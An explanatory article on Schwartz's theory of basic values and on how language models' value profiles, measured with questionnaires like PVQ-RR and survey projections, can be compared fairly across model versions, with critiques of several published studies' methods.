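# Comparing Schwartz value profiles of language models across model versions

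## What a Schwartz value profile is, and what it means for one to change

The theory of basic human values describes the broad goals that guide people's lives. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published it in 1992 with a list of ten values, and researchers have since tested it in dozens of countries, mostly by questionnaire. More recently, they have given the same questionnaires to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and scored the answers much as they would score a person's. A value profile is the set of scores, one per basic value, that one version of a model receives under one stated procedure. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest gives a value ranking.

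The ranking of values often changes when a developer releases a new version of a model. Whether this means the model's values have changed depends on what Schwartz meant by a value and on what the developer replaced.

### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz derived the ten values from three requirements of human existence: people have biological needs, they must coordinate with one another, and their groups must survive. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) traces conformity, for example, to coordination and group survival, because both require people to restrain impulses that might hurt others. The table lists all ten values, the four higher-order groups they belong to, and the narrower values that later work divided them into.

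| Higher-order group | Basic value | Central goal | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Tolerance, concern, nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Caring, dependability |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | Interpersonal, rules |
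| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Undivided |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Societal, personal |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Undivided |
| Between self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
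| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Undivided |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so self-direction, at the bottom, is next to universalism, at the top. Neighbours on the circle have compatible goals, and one action can often serve both. For example, Schwartz notes in *Basic Human Values* that achievement and power are compatible because personal success tends to strengthen a person's standing over others. Values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because pursuing success is likely to get in the way of helping people who need help. Schwartz (2022) points out that people can hold both values, but they act on them at different times and in different settings. Survey data from 67 countries support the arrangement.

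The circle also implies that if an outside variable, such as religiosity, correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall off steadily in both directions round the circle. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats a break in that pattern as a sign that several kinds of motivation are at work. Schwartz was writing about people, but the same reasoning suggests that in an orderly shift between two model versions, a version that ranks universalism higher than its predecessor did should tend to rank benevolence higher too, and power or achievement lower. If benevolence and power rise together, the shift is harder to read as a change of priorities, and the analyst should go back to the individual answers.

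The lines between the ten values are partly a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) returned to the original idea that the circle is a continuum, like the range of colours, which researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful. They chose 19 by looking for definitions with more than one component and questionnaire items that already fell into separate clusters, then tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. Most of the 19 are subdivisions of the original ten. Humility lies on the boundary between the higher-order groups of self-transcendence and conservation, and face (the protection of one's public image) lies between conservation and self-enhancement.

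Splitting the ten values into narrower ones can matter. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues describe, people who valued societal security tended to think that immigration had bad consequences, while personal security did not predict their views. A model's overall security score could stay the same while societal security rose and personal security fell. Similarly, universalism–nature may drop from first place to third, behind the other two kinds of universalism, without changing universalism's place in a profile of ten values. A rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many values were ranked.

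### Why a new order counts as a change

In the refined theory, everyone holds all 19 values to some degree, and people differ in which they place first (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*). Asking whether somebody "has" the value of tradition therefore doesn't distinguish them from anyone else. Schwartz characterises a person by the order of their values, because most actions serve some values at the expense of others. In his example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation, so whether a person goes depends on the relative importance they give these values.

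Schwartz describes an experiment in which the balance between benevolence and power mattered a good deal. Ninety students in Israel filled in a values questionnaire and then divided money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. To cooperate, a student had to give up a little of their own possible gain so that the other person got the most. Schwartz split the students into four groups, at the median on benevolence and at the median on power. Among those high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated. In each of the other groups, between 35% and 43% did, so students who prized both values cooperated less than half as often. The groups were small, averaging about 22 students, but across all 90, cooperation also correlated positively with benevolence (0.38) and negatively with power (−0.37).

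So a reordering can count as a change even if no value appears or disappears. A value can also change rank while its own rating stays the same. If one version's answers average 4.0 for tradition and 4.2 for security, and the next version's average 4.0 and 3.8, tradition now ranks above security. A version that rates every value half a point higher than its predecessor has the same priorities, so researchers usually subtract a respondent's average rating from each score (centring) before comparing profiles.

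### The questionnaires

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists 56 or 57 abstract terms with short explanations, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents rate each as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Many people are not used to thinking about values in the abstract, so Schwartz also wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Its respondents read brief descriptions of people, which do not identify values as the subject, and rate how similar each person is to them.

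The PVQ has three forms. PVQ-40 and the shorter PVQ-21, which is part of the European Social Survey, use portraits of up to two sentences. One portrait begins "It is important to him to be rich" and is followed by a sentence about wanting money and expensive things. The revised form, PVQ-RR, has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the 19 values. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives one for universalism–nature, "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents choose one of six answers, which Wang and colleagues number from 1 to 6: not like me at all, not like me, kind of like me, somewhat like me, like me, like me very much.

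The numbering of the response scale also varies. Schwartz's comparison of the instruments prints a scale that starts at 0. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* used PVQ-21 with 1 for "very much like me" and 6 for its opposite. An analyst who didn't notice that two scales ran in opposite directions would read identical answers as a complete reversal of values.

The forms also differ in how sharply they separate the values. Schwartz reports that all ten values were distinct in 80% of the samples that answered PVQ-RR, compared with 44% for PVQ-40 and 30% for the SVS. PVQ-21 reached 79%, but its samples were larger and came from relatively developed countries, both of which make the values easier to separate. PVQ-21 has only two items for most values, and its average reliability (Cronbach's alpha) is the lowest of the four, at 0.57 compared with 0.77 for PVQ-RR.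 Alpha rises towards 1 as the answers to one value's items agree with each other. The old and new versions' profiles should come from the same form.

All forms of the PVQ assume that respondents can recognise their own values when they compare themselves with other people. This is plausible for a person, but it is much less clear what "like me" refers to when a language model answers. Whether it refers to the same thing in two versions of a model is a question of measurement invariance.

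### What differs between two versions

A language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of books, articles and web pages. The result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the kinds of answer judges prefer. Both phases set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For a new release, a developer may redo both phases or only post-training.

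The system prompt and the use of a reasoning mode can change while the weights stay the same. A system prompt is text that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. In a reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Ye and colleagues note that an instruction to play a role may alter the values a model exhibits, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, treat weights, prompts and reasoning as joint causes of the values a model expresses. Schwartz explains that people's priorities at work may likewise vary around their general priorities, and that researchers can measure the work priorities by rewording the survey instructions. If the old version answered as a bank's customer assistant and the new one answered with no system prompt, the two profiles differ in context as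 well as in version, and the comparison cannot separate the effects.

The unit of comparison is therefore the model version, which is one fixed release identified by a dated snapshot or a particular set of weights. A product name such as "ChatGPT" does not identify a version, because it refers to a service whose weights, system prompt or default reasoning mode the developer can change without renaming it. Names such as GPT, Qwen and Llama are broader still, since each covers a model family, meaning the successive versions that one developer releases.

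Published studies do not always record exactly which model version they tested. For *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models on primary care* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to four models in November 2023. They identify GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by an "August 3 version" but give no version for Google's Bard. In a table of results by Zhang and colleagues, one DeepSeek model is listed only as "Chat". Anyone comparing a newer model with those entries would have to guess which older model was tested.

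Even when both versions are recorded, "change" only loosely describes the difference between their profiles. Schwartz explains changes in the same person's values by ageing, life stage or historical events. A successor with a new base model is closer to a different respondent, even though it comes from the same developer. Two versions that share a base model and differ only in post-training are closer to one respondent surveyed twice.

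### What a changed ranking might show

Suppose an analyst knows which two model versions are being compared, gives both the same questionnaire form under the same prompt, and still finds different value rankings. The analyst might draw conclusions of quite different strength from this result.

A changed profile means, at a minimum, that the newer version gives different ratings for the same portraits. This is a claim about output under one procedure, and it needs enough repetition to show that the difference exceeds the noise floor, which is the difference one would expect between two profiles if the model had not changed. The ratings can differ for uninteresting reasons. For example, a version that has become reluctant to describe itself as "like" anybody may choose the middle of the scale on every item, and a few answers will then determine the order of its nearly equal scores. On PVQ-RR,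 changing a single answer by one step shifts the score of one of the 19 values by a third of a point.

A stronger claim is that the stated priorities changed, meaning the order of values that the answers imply. This requires the items for each value to give consistent results. If universalism rose, it should have risen across most of its portraits, not just on one sentence about nature, and the portraits must measure the values in the same way for both versions. Even then, the claim is only about how the model describes itself, and perhaps only about how the character evoked by the prompt describes itself.

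The strongest claim is that the dispositions which guide behaviour changed. The new version would then settle a conflict between, say, a user's independence and social convention differently from the old one, even in a task that does not resemble a questionnaire. For people, Schwartz defines values as guiding principles, which nearly implies a link to behaviour, and there is moderate evidence for that link. Besides the cooperation experiment, Schwartz reports a study of 2,849 adults around Rome, in which voting for the centre-right over the centre-left correlated at −0.28 with universalism and at 0.20 with security. Such correlations cannot be assumed to hold for a model, because post-training might teach it to describe itself in one way and handle tasks in another. The claim therefore needs behavioural validation, which is evidence that the profile predicts what the model does in tasks unlike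 the questionnaire.

### Whether "values" is the right word

Researchers disagree on whether the word "values" fits models. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues write of "value-like constructs" and explicitly do not credit models with values in the human sense. They interpret a high score for universalism as a tendency in the outputs that reflects patterns in the training data. In their review, Ye and colleagues similarly define constructs across the field as "synthetic behavioral manifestation", meaning systematic patterns of responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind them. They consider it unsettled whether the tests capture meaningful latent patterns or only sophisticated statistical mimicry of human answers.

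Zhang and colleagues go much further, defining a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows in its judgments across diverse contexts. They claim to have confirmed that models have such a structure. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, over 625 scenarios, and placed the results in a ten-dimensional space of Schwartz values together with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international poll. Each model's answers varied from query to query but clustered around a centre. Most models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

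That is good evidence that models have characteristic patterns of answers, but weaker evidence that they have underlying preferences. Part of the case for stability comes from an emoji-prediction task, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave answers that were far more consistent than accurate (though more than half of the queries still drew differing answers over five runs). A model can answer consistently about emojis without valuing anything. Zhang and colleagues also emphasize the models' narrow spread, which for 11 of 21 representative models was smaller than that of any national group. But this compares one model's repeated answers with the differences among thousands of people, and we would expect a single respondent to vary less than a country.

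Schwartz defines values as beliefs tied to feeling. They refer to desirable goals, hold across situations, serve as standards, and have an order of importance that guides action. A ranking is direct evidence of the order of importance and of little else. Repeating the questionnaire in varied contexts can show whether the order holds across situations, but only tests of behaviour can show whether it guides action. A comparison of two versions can ignore whether a model has feelings about what it rates, which no set of ratings can establish. The link to action is harder to ignore, because readers tend to assume it when they see the word "values". Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, though careful about terms, conclude from four written medical dilemmas that the models' value-like constructs "shape ethical decision-making". This is a claim about what guides behaviour, so it needs behavioural evidence.

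## What published comparisons of model versions have found

Most of the evidence on changes between model versions comes from studies designed for other purposes. Researchers usually give one instrument to many models at once, some of which happen to come from the same developer. The results can show that two versions scored differently, but rarely why, because the researchers did not choose versions that matched in size, post-training or reasoning mode. A study designed to follow a model family would test successive releases of similar size, in the same mode and with the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this design in the part of their 106-model study that traces the GPT, Qwen and Llama families.

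### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023

*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) reports PVQ-RR results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2, collected in August 2023. The study was concerned with mental health care, where a chatbot's priorities could influence its advice. It also allows a comparison between two OpenAI versions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although that was not its aim. All four models are now several generations old, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

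The researchers told each model that its creators had given it "a certain personality style" and asked it how well each portrait matched the style those creators wanted. Each model completed all 57 items ten times, in separate browser tabs and at default settings. The researchers averaged the runs and centred the scores. They also collected ten completions with a slightly reworded prompt and report that the two wordings gave highly consistent answers. The scores describe each model's account of what its developer intended, so GPT-4 could differ from GPT-3.5 simply because its training data contained more text about OpenAI.

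When the researchers split each model's runs into two halves, the halves agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.94). Cronbach's alpha was also high, from 0.74 for tradition to 0.97 for stimulation, but they calculated it from all 40 completions together. If one model rates every achievement portrait high and another rates every one low, alpha will be high even if neither model repeats itself closely. Alpha is therefore good evidence that the items for a value rise and fall together from model to model, but weaker evidence that any one version answers consistently.

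Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compared four language models with the median scores of 49 cultural groups, totaling 53,472 people. All four models scored above the human median on universalism and below it on achievement, power and face. GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 also scored above the median on self-direction and below it on societal security, while GPT-3.5 did neither. The differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might reflect more emphasis on independence and less on social order in OpenAI's newer model, but these comparisons alone do not establish that.

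The tests do not fully support that conclusion. The researchers compared each model with the human median, and one version can differ significantly from the median while another does not, even if the two versions do not differ significantly from each other. The researchers also mention that where only three of the four models reached significance, the fourth came close. Their heatmap shows t values, which divide the gap between a model and the median by a measure of how much the model's answers varied over ten runs. A version whose answers barely vary can get a large t value for a small gap, so a darker square for GPT-4 might only mean that its answers varied less.

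Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compared the models using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best separate groups. Two combinations accounted for over 99% of the separation, and the overall test was highly significant. But the test covered all four models together, and they came from three companies, so large differences between companies could produce this result even if the two GPT versions differed only a little.

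The study also gave each model two mental-health dilemmas, ten times each. One pitted universalism against power, and the other pitted self-direction against tradition. All 80 answers favoured universalism or self-direction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both chose self-direction all ten times, so the apparent difference between the two versions did not show in their choices. Both may well have rated self-direction far above tradition, in which case the dilemma was too easy to tell them apart.

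### How the 106-model study derives value scores

Zhang and colleagues derived Schwartz scores from models' answers to 242 World Values Survey questions, rather than from one of Schwartz's questionnaires. The questions came from the survey's seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, and covered religion, politics, economics and social life. Before each question, the prompt placed the model in a situation. The situations varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank, each at five levels, for a total of 625 scenarios. Asking all 242 questions in every scenario took roughly 150,000 queries per model.

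To derive the scores, the team had five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) independently label each question with the values it bears on, and settled the labels by majority vote. Answer options were converted to numbers between 0 and 1. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the questions with that label. For a model, the formula calculates a result for each question from the probabilities of the answer options, then adds up these results, each with a plus or minus sign. An average and a signed sum are not naturally on the same scale, so the exact distances between models and people depend on how the code rescales them.

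The labels are the weakest part of this procedure. For example, all five models labelled a survey question about the importance of friends in the respondent's life as a question about stimulation and conformity. An answer of "very important" earns the full score of 1 for both values, even though they are on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle. Benevolence would be a more natural label. Zhang and colleagues treat the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on much the same text can share a mistake, and most of the five labellers were also among the models tested.

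Under this scoring, the average human respondent's top three values are universalism, power and conformity. But when people answer Schwartz's own questionnaires, power ranks last or nearly last in most countries. The study's power score must therefore at least partly measure something other than power, and its stimulation score may have the same problem.

Comparisons between versions avoid some of these problems. Every version answered the same questions with the same labels, so a difference in scores reflects a difference in answers. But "stimulation" or "self-direction" may not be the right name for what differed.

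### Four GPT releases

The study's main table includes four full-size GPT models, shown here in order of release. Distance is measured from the average human respondent. For comparison, the average distance between humans is 0.527. Dispersion is how widely a model's results spread across queries.

| Version | Leading values, in order | Distance from human mean | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | 1.079 | 0.099 |
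| GPT-4o | Stimulation, universalism, achievement | 0.952 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction | 1.027 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism | 0.974 | 0.150 |

Stimulation ranks first in every version, and the changes are all in second and third place. Universalism displaces self-direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, but the reverse happens between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the apparent direction of change depends on which two versions are compared. The table gives ranks without scores, so some of the values that swapped places may have been almost tied.

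Size seems to matter as much as generation. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, has stimulation, hedonism and self-direction as its leading values and lies 1.138 from the human mean. The gap of 0.186 between it and GPT-4o is larger than the gap between any two of the full-size releases. The pattern is clearer in Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Qwen2.5-7B and its successor Qwen3-8B share self-direction, achievement and stimulation as their leading values, though the last two are in a different order. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, which is the same size, both have achievement, benevolence and hedonism instead. A reader comparing a small old version with a large new one could easily mistake an effect of size for a change in the developer's approach.

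Zhang and colleagues also report leading values inconsistently when they sort the human respondents into five types. They describe the most common type as high in stimulation and self-direction, but their table lists its leading values as power, universalism and conformity. They describe another type as high in power and self-direction, but the table lists universalism, tradition and conformity. Either the text and the table use different criteria or one of them contains errors. Until this is resolved, the ranks for models also deserve some caution.

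### Do profiles consolidate over generations?

Zhang and colleagues claim that value profiles become more compact with each generation of a model family, a process they call crystallization. They plot results for three families as clouds of points: GPT (GPT-2, GPT-4o and GPT-5), Qwen (Qwen-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B) and Llama (Llama-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B). They interpret the clouds as becoming denser and more distinct with each generation, most of all for GPT.

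In the table, dispersion rises from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, falls for GPT-4.1 and then nearly doubles for GPT-5, so the models do not tighten steadily across versions. GPT-5 has the highest figure of the six GPT models listed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are among the newest models in the table, have by far the highest dispersion, at 0.453 and 0.480. The study reports a higher average dispersion for closed models (0.159) than for open ones (0.110), although the idea of crystallization would suggest that the large commercial models are tighter than the small open ones. The twelve closed models in the table actually average 0.186. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the lower figure for open models but argue that these models are less settled because they are scattered over different regions of the value space. That scatter is a difference between models, whereas the claim about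 generations concerns the spread within each model.

The Qwen results offer some evidence that dispersion is lower in newer versions. It falls from 0.210 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.169 for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.083 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.079 for Qwen3-8B. However, the second drop is tiny, and both newer models are also slightly larger.

The claim may still hold over the longer span from GPT-2 to GPT-5, since the main table does not include GPT-2. But these models differ in much more than generation. GPT-2, from 2019, is a base model, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 are assistants, and the study finds that instruction tuning makes a model's cloud more compact. GPT-2's answers could also be scattered because it barely follows survey questions, which would reflect its abilities rather than how firmly it holds a value.

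Low dispersion may not mean firm values in newer models either. The queries put each model in 625 situations, so a model that responds to the situation described will give more varied answers than one that ignores it. GPT-5's wider spread might mean it adapts better to the situation in the prompt. If so, dispersion measures sensitivity to context, and a developer could raise it between versions without changing how the model answers when the prompt describes no situation.

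Elsewhere in the same article, Zhang and colleagues report that successive releases in a model family have divergent value profiles, and they conclude that updates "continuously reposition" a model's values. This is compatible with their claim of shrinkage, because profiles can become less spread out while their centre moves. Only the movement of the centre matters for comparing value rankings, and the evidence for it is better than for shrinkage.

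### What a two-dimensional plot can establish

The plots of the three families use UMAP, a method for drawing data with many dimensions on a flat page. UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space, here the ten dimensions of Schwartz values, and arranges the points on the page so that neighbours stay close together. It is good at showing that some points form a group, but less reliable for judging how far apart two groups are or how dense each one is, because it adjusts its scale to the local density of the data. Points that look tightly clustered on the page may therefore be more spread out in the original ten dimensions.

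Zhang and colleagues fix the map using the human respondents and then place the models on it, which adds a further difficulty because most models are far from any national group. If the method positions a model according to the people it differs from least, its position on the map may be a poor guide to its actual values.

This problem also affects the dispersion figures, because the team calculated them from the size of an ellipse drawn around each model's cloud of points on the two-dimensional map. The figures that count against steady tightening are therefore no more reliable than the plots that suggest it. The study has a better measure, the total variance in the original ten dimensions, which the team used to compare models with national populations. Calculating this variance for each version would be a much fairer test of whether the spread steadily tightens.

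The plots alone give a badly wrong order for how close five GPT models are to the human mean. These models have distances both on the map and in the main table, where the figures appear to come from the original ten dimensions. GPT-4o is the closest of the five to the human mean in the table but the farthest on the map, at 5.275, compared with 3.876 for GPT-5.

Even taken at face value, the map shows no trend towards or away from the human centre. GPT-2 lies 4.818 from the centre and GPT-5.2 lies 4.834 from it, and in between, the distance jumps from 3.876 for GPT-5 to 6.723 for GPT-5.1. These distances rule out a steady move away from human values with each generation. Two models at the same distance can still have different profiles, because they can lie on different sides of the centre.

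The Qwen base models come closest to a controlled series in the study because they include four generations at similar sizes. Their distances from the human centre on the map are listed below (B stands for billions of parameters).

| Approximate size | Qwen | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B to 1.8B | 6.081 | 6.589 | 3.027 | 1.255 |
| 7B to 8B | 5.424 | 7.112 | 4.072 | 5.621 |
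| 14B | 6.119 | 3.106 | 6.379 | 3.853 |

From the earliest version to the latest, the smallest Qwen models move much closer to the human distribution, while the middle-sized ones end at about the same distance. The largest alternate between moving closer and moving farther away. These figures do not support Zhang and colleagues' description of later and larger Qwen models as progressively farther from the human distribution. Llama models show no steady trend either. Among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the distance rises from 2.873 in the first generation to 4.023 in Llama 2, then falls to 1.704 in Llama 3.1.

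Qwen models of different sizes do not move in roughly the same direction from one generation to the next, as they would be expected to if a generation had a characteristic effect on values. Each training run may shift a model's answers in its own way, or UMAP distances may be too unstable to show a common direction. We cannot distinguish between these explanations with these data.

### Ratings of everyday advice

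Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) suspected that annotators who decide which value a text expresses mostly record their own stereotypes. To check, in *Value Portrait* they drew 20 items from each of two existing datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, asked people whether they would say or do the same, and compared the answers with those people's scores on a Schwartz questionnaire. Only one of the 20 ValueNet labels and two of the 20 FULCRA labels matched the values of the people who agreed with the item. The samples were small, and fewer than half of the ValueNet items correlated clearly with any value. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any study that relies on assigned labels, including the 106-model study, whose labels came from five language models.

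Value Portrait derives its labels from people's answers instead. Han and colleagues selected 104 real questions, 26 from each of four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each question, giving 520 items. The researchers recruited 681 people to complete PVQ-21 and rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each item. If people who scored higher on a value tended to rate a reply as more similar to their own thoughts (a correlation of at least 0.3), the item was labeled with that value.

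The models then answered the same question about the same replies. Each of the 44 models was given every item under six prompts, three of which reversed the order of the answer options. The researchers averaged the ratings and centred them. The items for each value had good internal consistency, with alphas from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power.

A good share of this method's items may have little to do with the value they count towards. Testing 520 replies against ten values means 5,200 correlations. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce more than 200 apparent matches, and they found 549. Some items are at least as hard to defend as the survey question about friends. Agreement with a reply saying that love combines emotional connection, shared experience and dedication correlated positively with power and negatively with benevolence. Agreement with another,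 which advises a lonely person to get back in touch with family and old friends, correlated most strongly with achievement.

Han and colleagues found that most of the 44 models they tested favoured benevolence, security and self-direction and scored low on power, achievement and tradition. They did not track a model family over time, but their comparison of model sizes is relevant to comparing versions. Larger models had more pronounced profiles than smaller models of the same family, which had similar scores across all ten values. Small changes in those scores could therefore reorder a small model's values. If a developer replaces a small model with a large one, the new profile may be more pronounced simply because the model is larger.

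In the other contrast, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini scored markedly higher on benevolence than the average of the other GPT models, and the researchers report the same pattern in other families. They speculate that step-by-step reasoning may progressively reinforce certain ethical leanings, but these models also differ from the others in their training. The 106-model study, which switched reasoning on and off in the same models, found the largest increases in hedonism and achievement. Reasoning alone therefore probably explains some of the difference between a reasoning model and a predecessor that answers directly, but the findings differ on which values it favours.

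### Which findings recur

The three studies define a high score differently. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compare each model with the human median, while Han and colleagues compare each value with the model's own average. Zhang and colleagues studied 106 models and list 22 of them individually. For those 22, the table below counts how often each value is among a model's top three.

| Value | PVQ-RR, 4 models | Value Portrait, 44 models | Survey projection, 22 models |
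|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Above human median in three | High | 12 |
| Universalism | Above human median in all | Near average | 8 |
| Benevolence | Varied between models | High | 6 |
| Achievement | Below human median in all | Low | 11 |
| Security | Below human median in three | High | 0 |
| Power | Below human median in all | Low | 1 |

Self-direction is fairly high and power is low in all three studies. The result for power is especially convincing because it holds even in the survey projection, where power ranks second for the average person. Both results hold across different questions, different scoring methods and largely different models, so they probably reflect something general about how assistants answer.

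Universalism and benevolence do not rank highest as consistently as one might expect of models trained to be helpful and harmless. Some of the disagreement between studies is only apparent, because people in most countries already rank benevolence at or near the top, so a model could rank it first and still score no higher than the human median. The same reasoning could reconcile the results for security, but only if the models in the two questionnaire-based studies rated security well above their own average and people rated it higher still.

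The results for achievement are harder to reconcile. It is low in both studies that used Schwartz's questionnaires, either directly or to validate their items, but it is among the leading values for half the models in the survey projection. Stimulation also comes first for 11 of the 22 models in the projection, including all six GPT models, but is close to average in Value Portrait. The most likely explanation is how the projection assigns survey questions to values, particularly the question about friends. Until someone tests the same versions with both instruments, a finding that a model "puts stimulation first" should be read as a result about that scoring method.

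The studies agree about models in general, but not about changes between versions. Two of them can be roughly compared on only one change, the move from GPT-3.5 to its successors, where one suggests that self-direction rose and the other that it fell. In the PVQ-RR study, GPT-4 scored above the human median on self-direction and GPT-3.5 did not. In the survey projection, self-direction ranked second for GPT-3.5-turbo and had dropped out of the top three by GPT-4o. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the successors are different models and the scores have different reference points. But neither result confirms the other, and an apparent rise or fall in self-direction could depend on the instrument used.

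## Collecting and scoring two profiles that can be compared

Published profiles of two model versions seldom use the same instrument, prompt and scoring method, so an analyst comparing the versions usually has to collect new profiles for both. The analyst specifies the two versions, chooses an instrument, keeps all other conditions the same, decides how to present the items and treat refusals, and runs both versions in the same period. A careless choice at any of these steps can produce a difference between the profiles that the models didn't cause.

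### Fixing both versions

The analyst should record each version's dated snapshot or weights before asking it anything. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different ways of measuring a model's values agree. Its unit of study is a "configuration", which consists of the weights, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the conversation format, the program that runs the model and the settings that govern how it picks each token. The study also keeps every prompt with its hash, a short code that changes if any character of the text changes, so anyone can check that two versions received the same questions.

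If the old version runs on one hosting service and the new version on another, the analyst cannot tell a difference between services from a difference between versions. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 106-model study, accessed ten models through four commercial services and note that such services do not reveal the hardware behind a request.

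### Choosing one instrument

PVQ-RR is the natural choice for a claim about stated priorities because it separates 19 values and has a large body of human data behind it. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested it in 32 languages and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. A change in the rank of one of the other four is weaker evidence that the model's stated priorities changed, even if the rest of the comparison is sound. An analyst comparing the new profile with an older published one should use the same form as the older study.

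Dilemmas are the main alternative. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues wrote 36 scenario templates, each setting two opposing values against each other. In one, a country's plan for regional dominance would wreck its downstream neighbours' ecosystem. They also gave the same ten models PVQ-40, and the two instruments produced different priorities. For all ten models, tradition and benevolence were relatively more important in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire. Conformity was relatively less important for nine of them, with an average drop of about one point on a six-point scale.

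Chetvergov and colleagues found a similar gap when models rated replies, chose between replies, and wrote their own answers to the same situations. Across 17 configurations, the order of values implied by a model's ratings had a median rank correlation of 0.73 with the order implied by its choices, but only 0.43 with the order implied by its free text. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about support and financial advice, chose a different reply in all eight head-to-head comparisons, and wrote an answer about legal options and safety. A questionnaire profile of the old version therefore cannot be compared with a dilemma profile of the new one, and averaging the two kinds of profile would hide the disagreement.

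Both model versions should also answer the same individual items. Researchers who test people repeatedly often avoid reusing items, because people remember their answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) studied whether talking to a chatbot shifts people's values, and split PVQ-RR into three sets of 19 portraits so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. The sets were well matched, but their average scores for some groups of values still differed by up to 0.37 points. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier answers to remember, so both versions can answer identical portraits, which avoids this source of error.

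### Keeping the prompt the same

The instructions define what "like me" refers to. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, asked models how much each person described "is like you". Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told models to compare the person with their "core principles and operational directives", and forbade them to answer that they were an AI without feelings. Scores from the two prompts measure different things, even if they come from the same weights. The wording of the portraits can also vary. Rozen and colleagues used the male version for half their runs and the female version for the other half, while Zhang, Xiao and colleagues wrote "this person" throughout.

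It is safer to give both models the same several wordings of the instructions and average the results. A newer version may react differently to a particular phrase, and with a single prompt that reaction would look like a change in values. The same reasoning applies to the order of the answer options. Chetvergov and colleagues presented every paired choice in both orders and found that position influenced the choices of all 18 configurations that met their reporting criteria. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second, so a fixed order could favour an answer in the old version and count against it in the new one.

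Both versions should have the same system prompt, or none. They should also run in the same reasoning mode, since turning reasoning on can change a profile by itself. If the versions share no mode, the analyst can only report the difference in mode alongside the difference in scores. The test language should also match, and someone who cares about several languages should collect a separate pair of profiles in each, using Schwartz's official translations where they exist.

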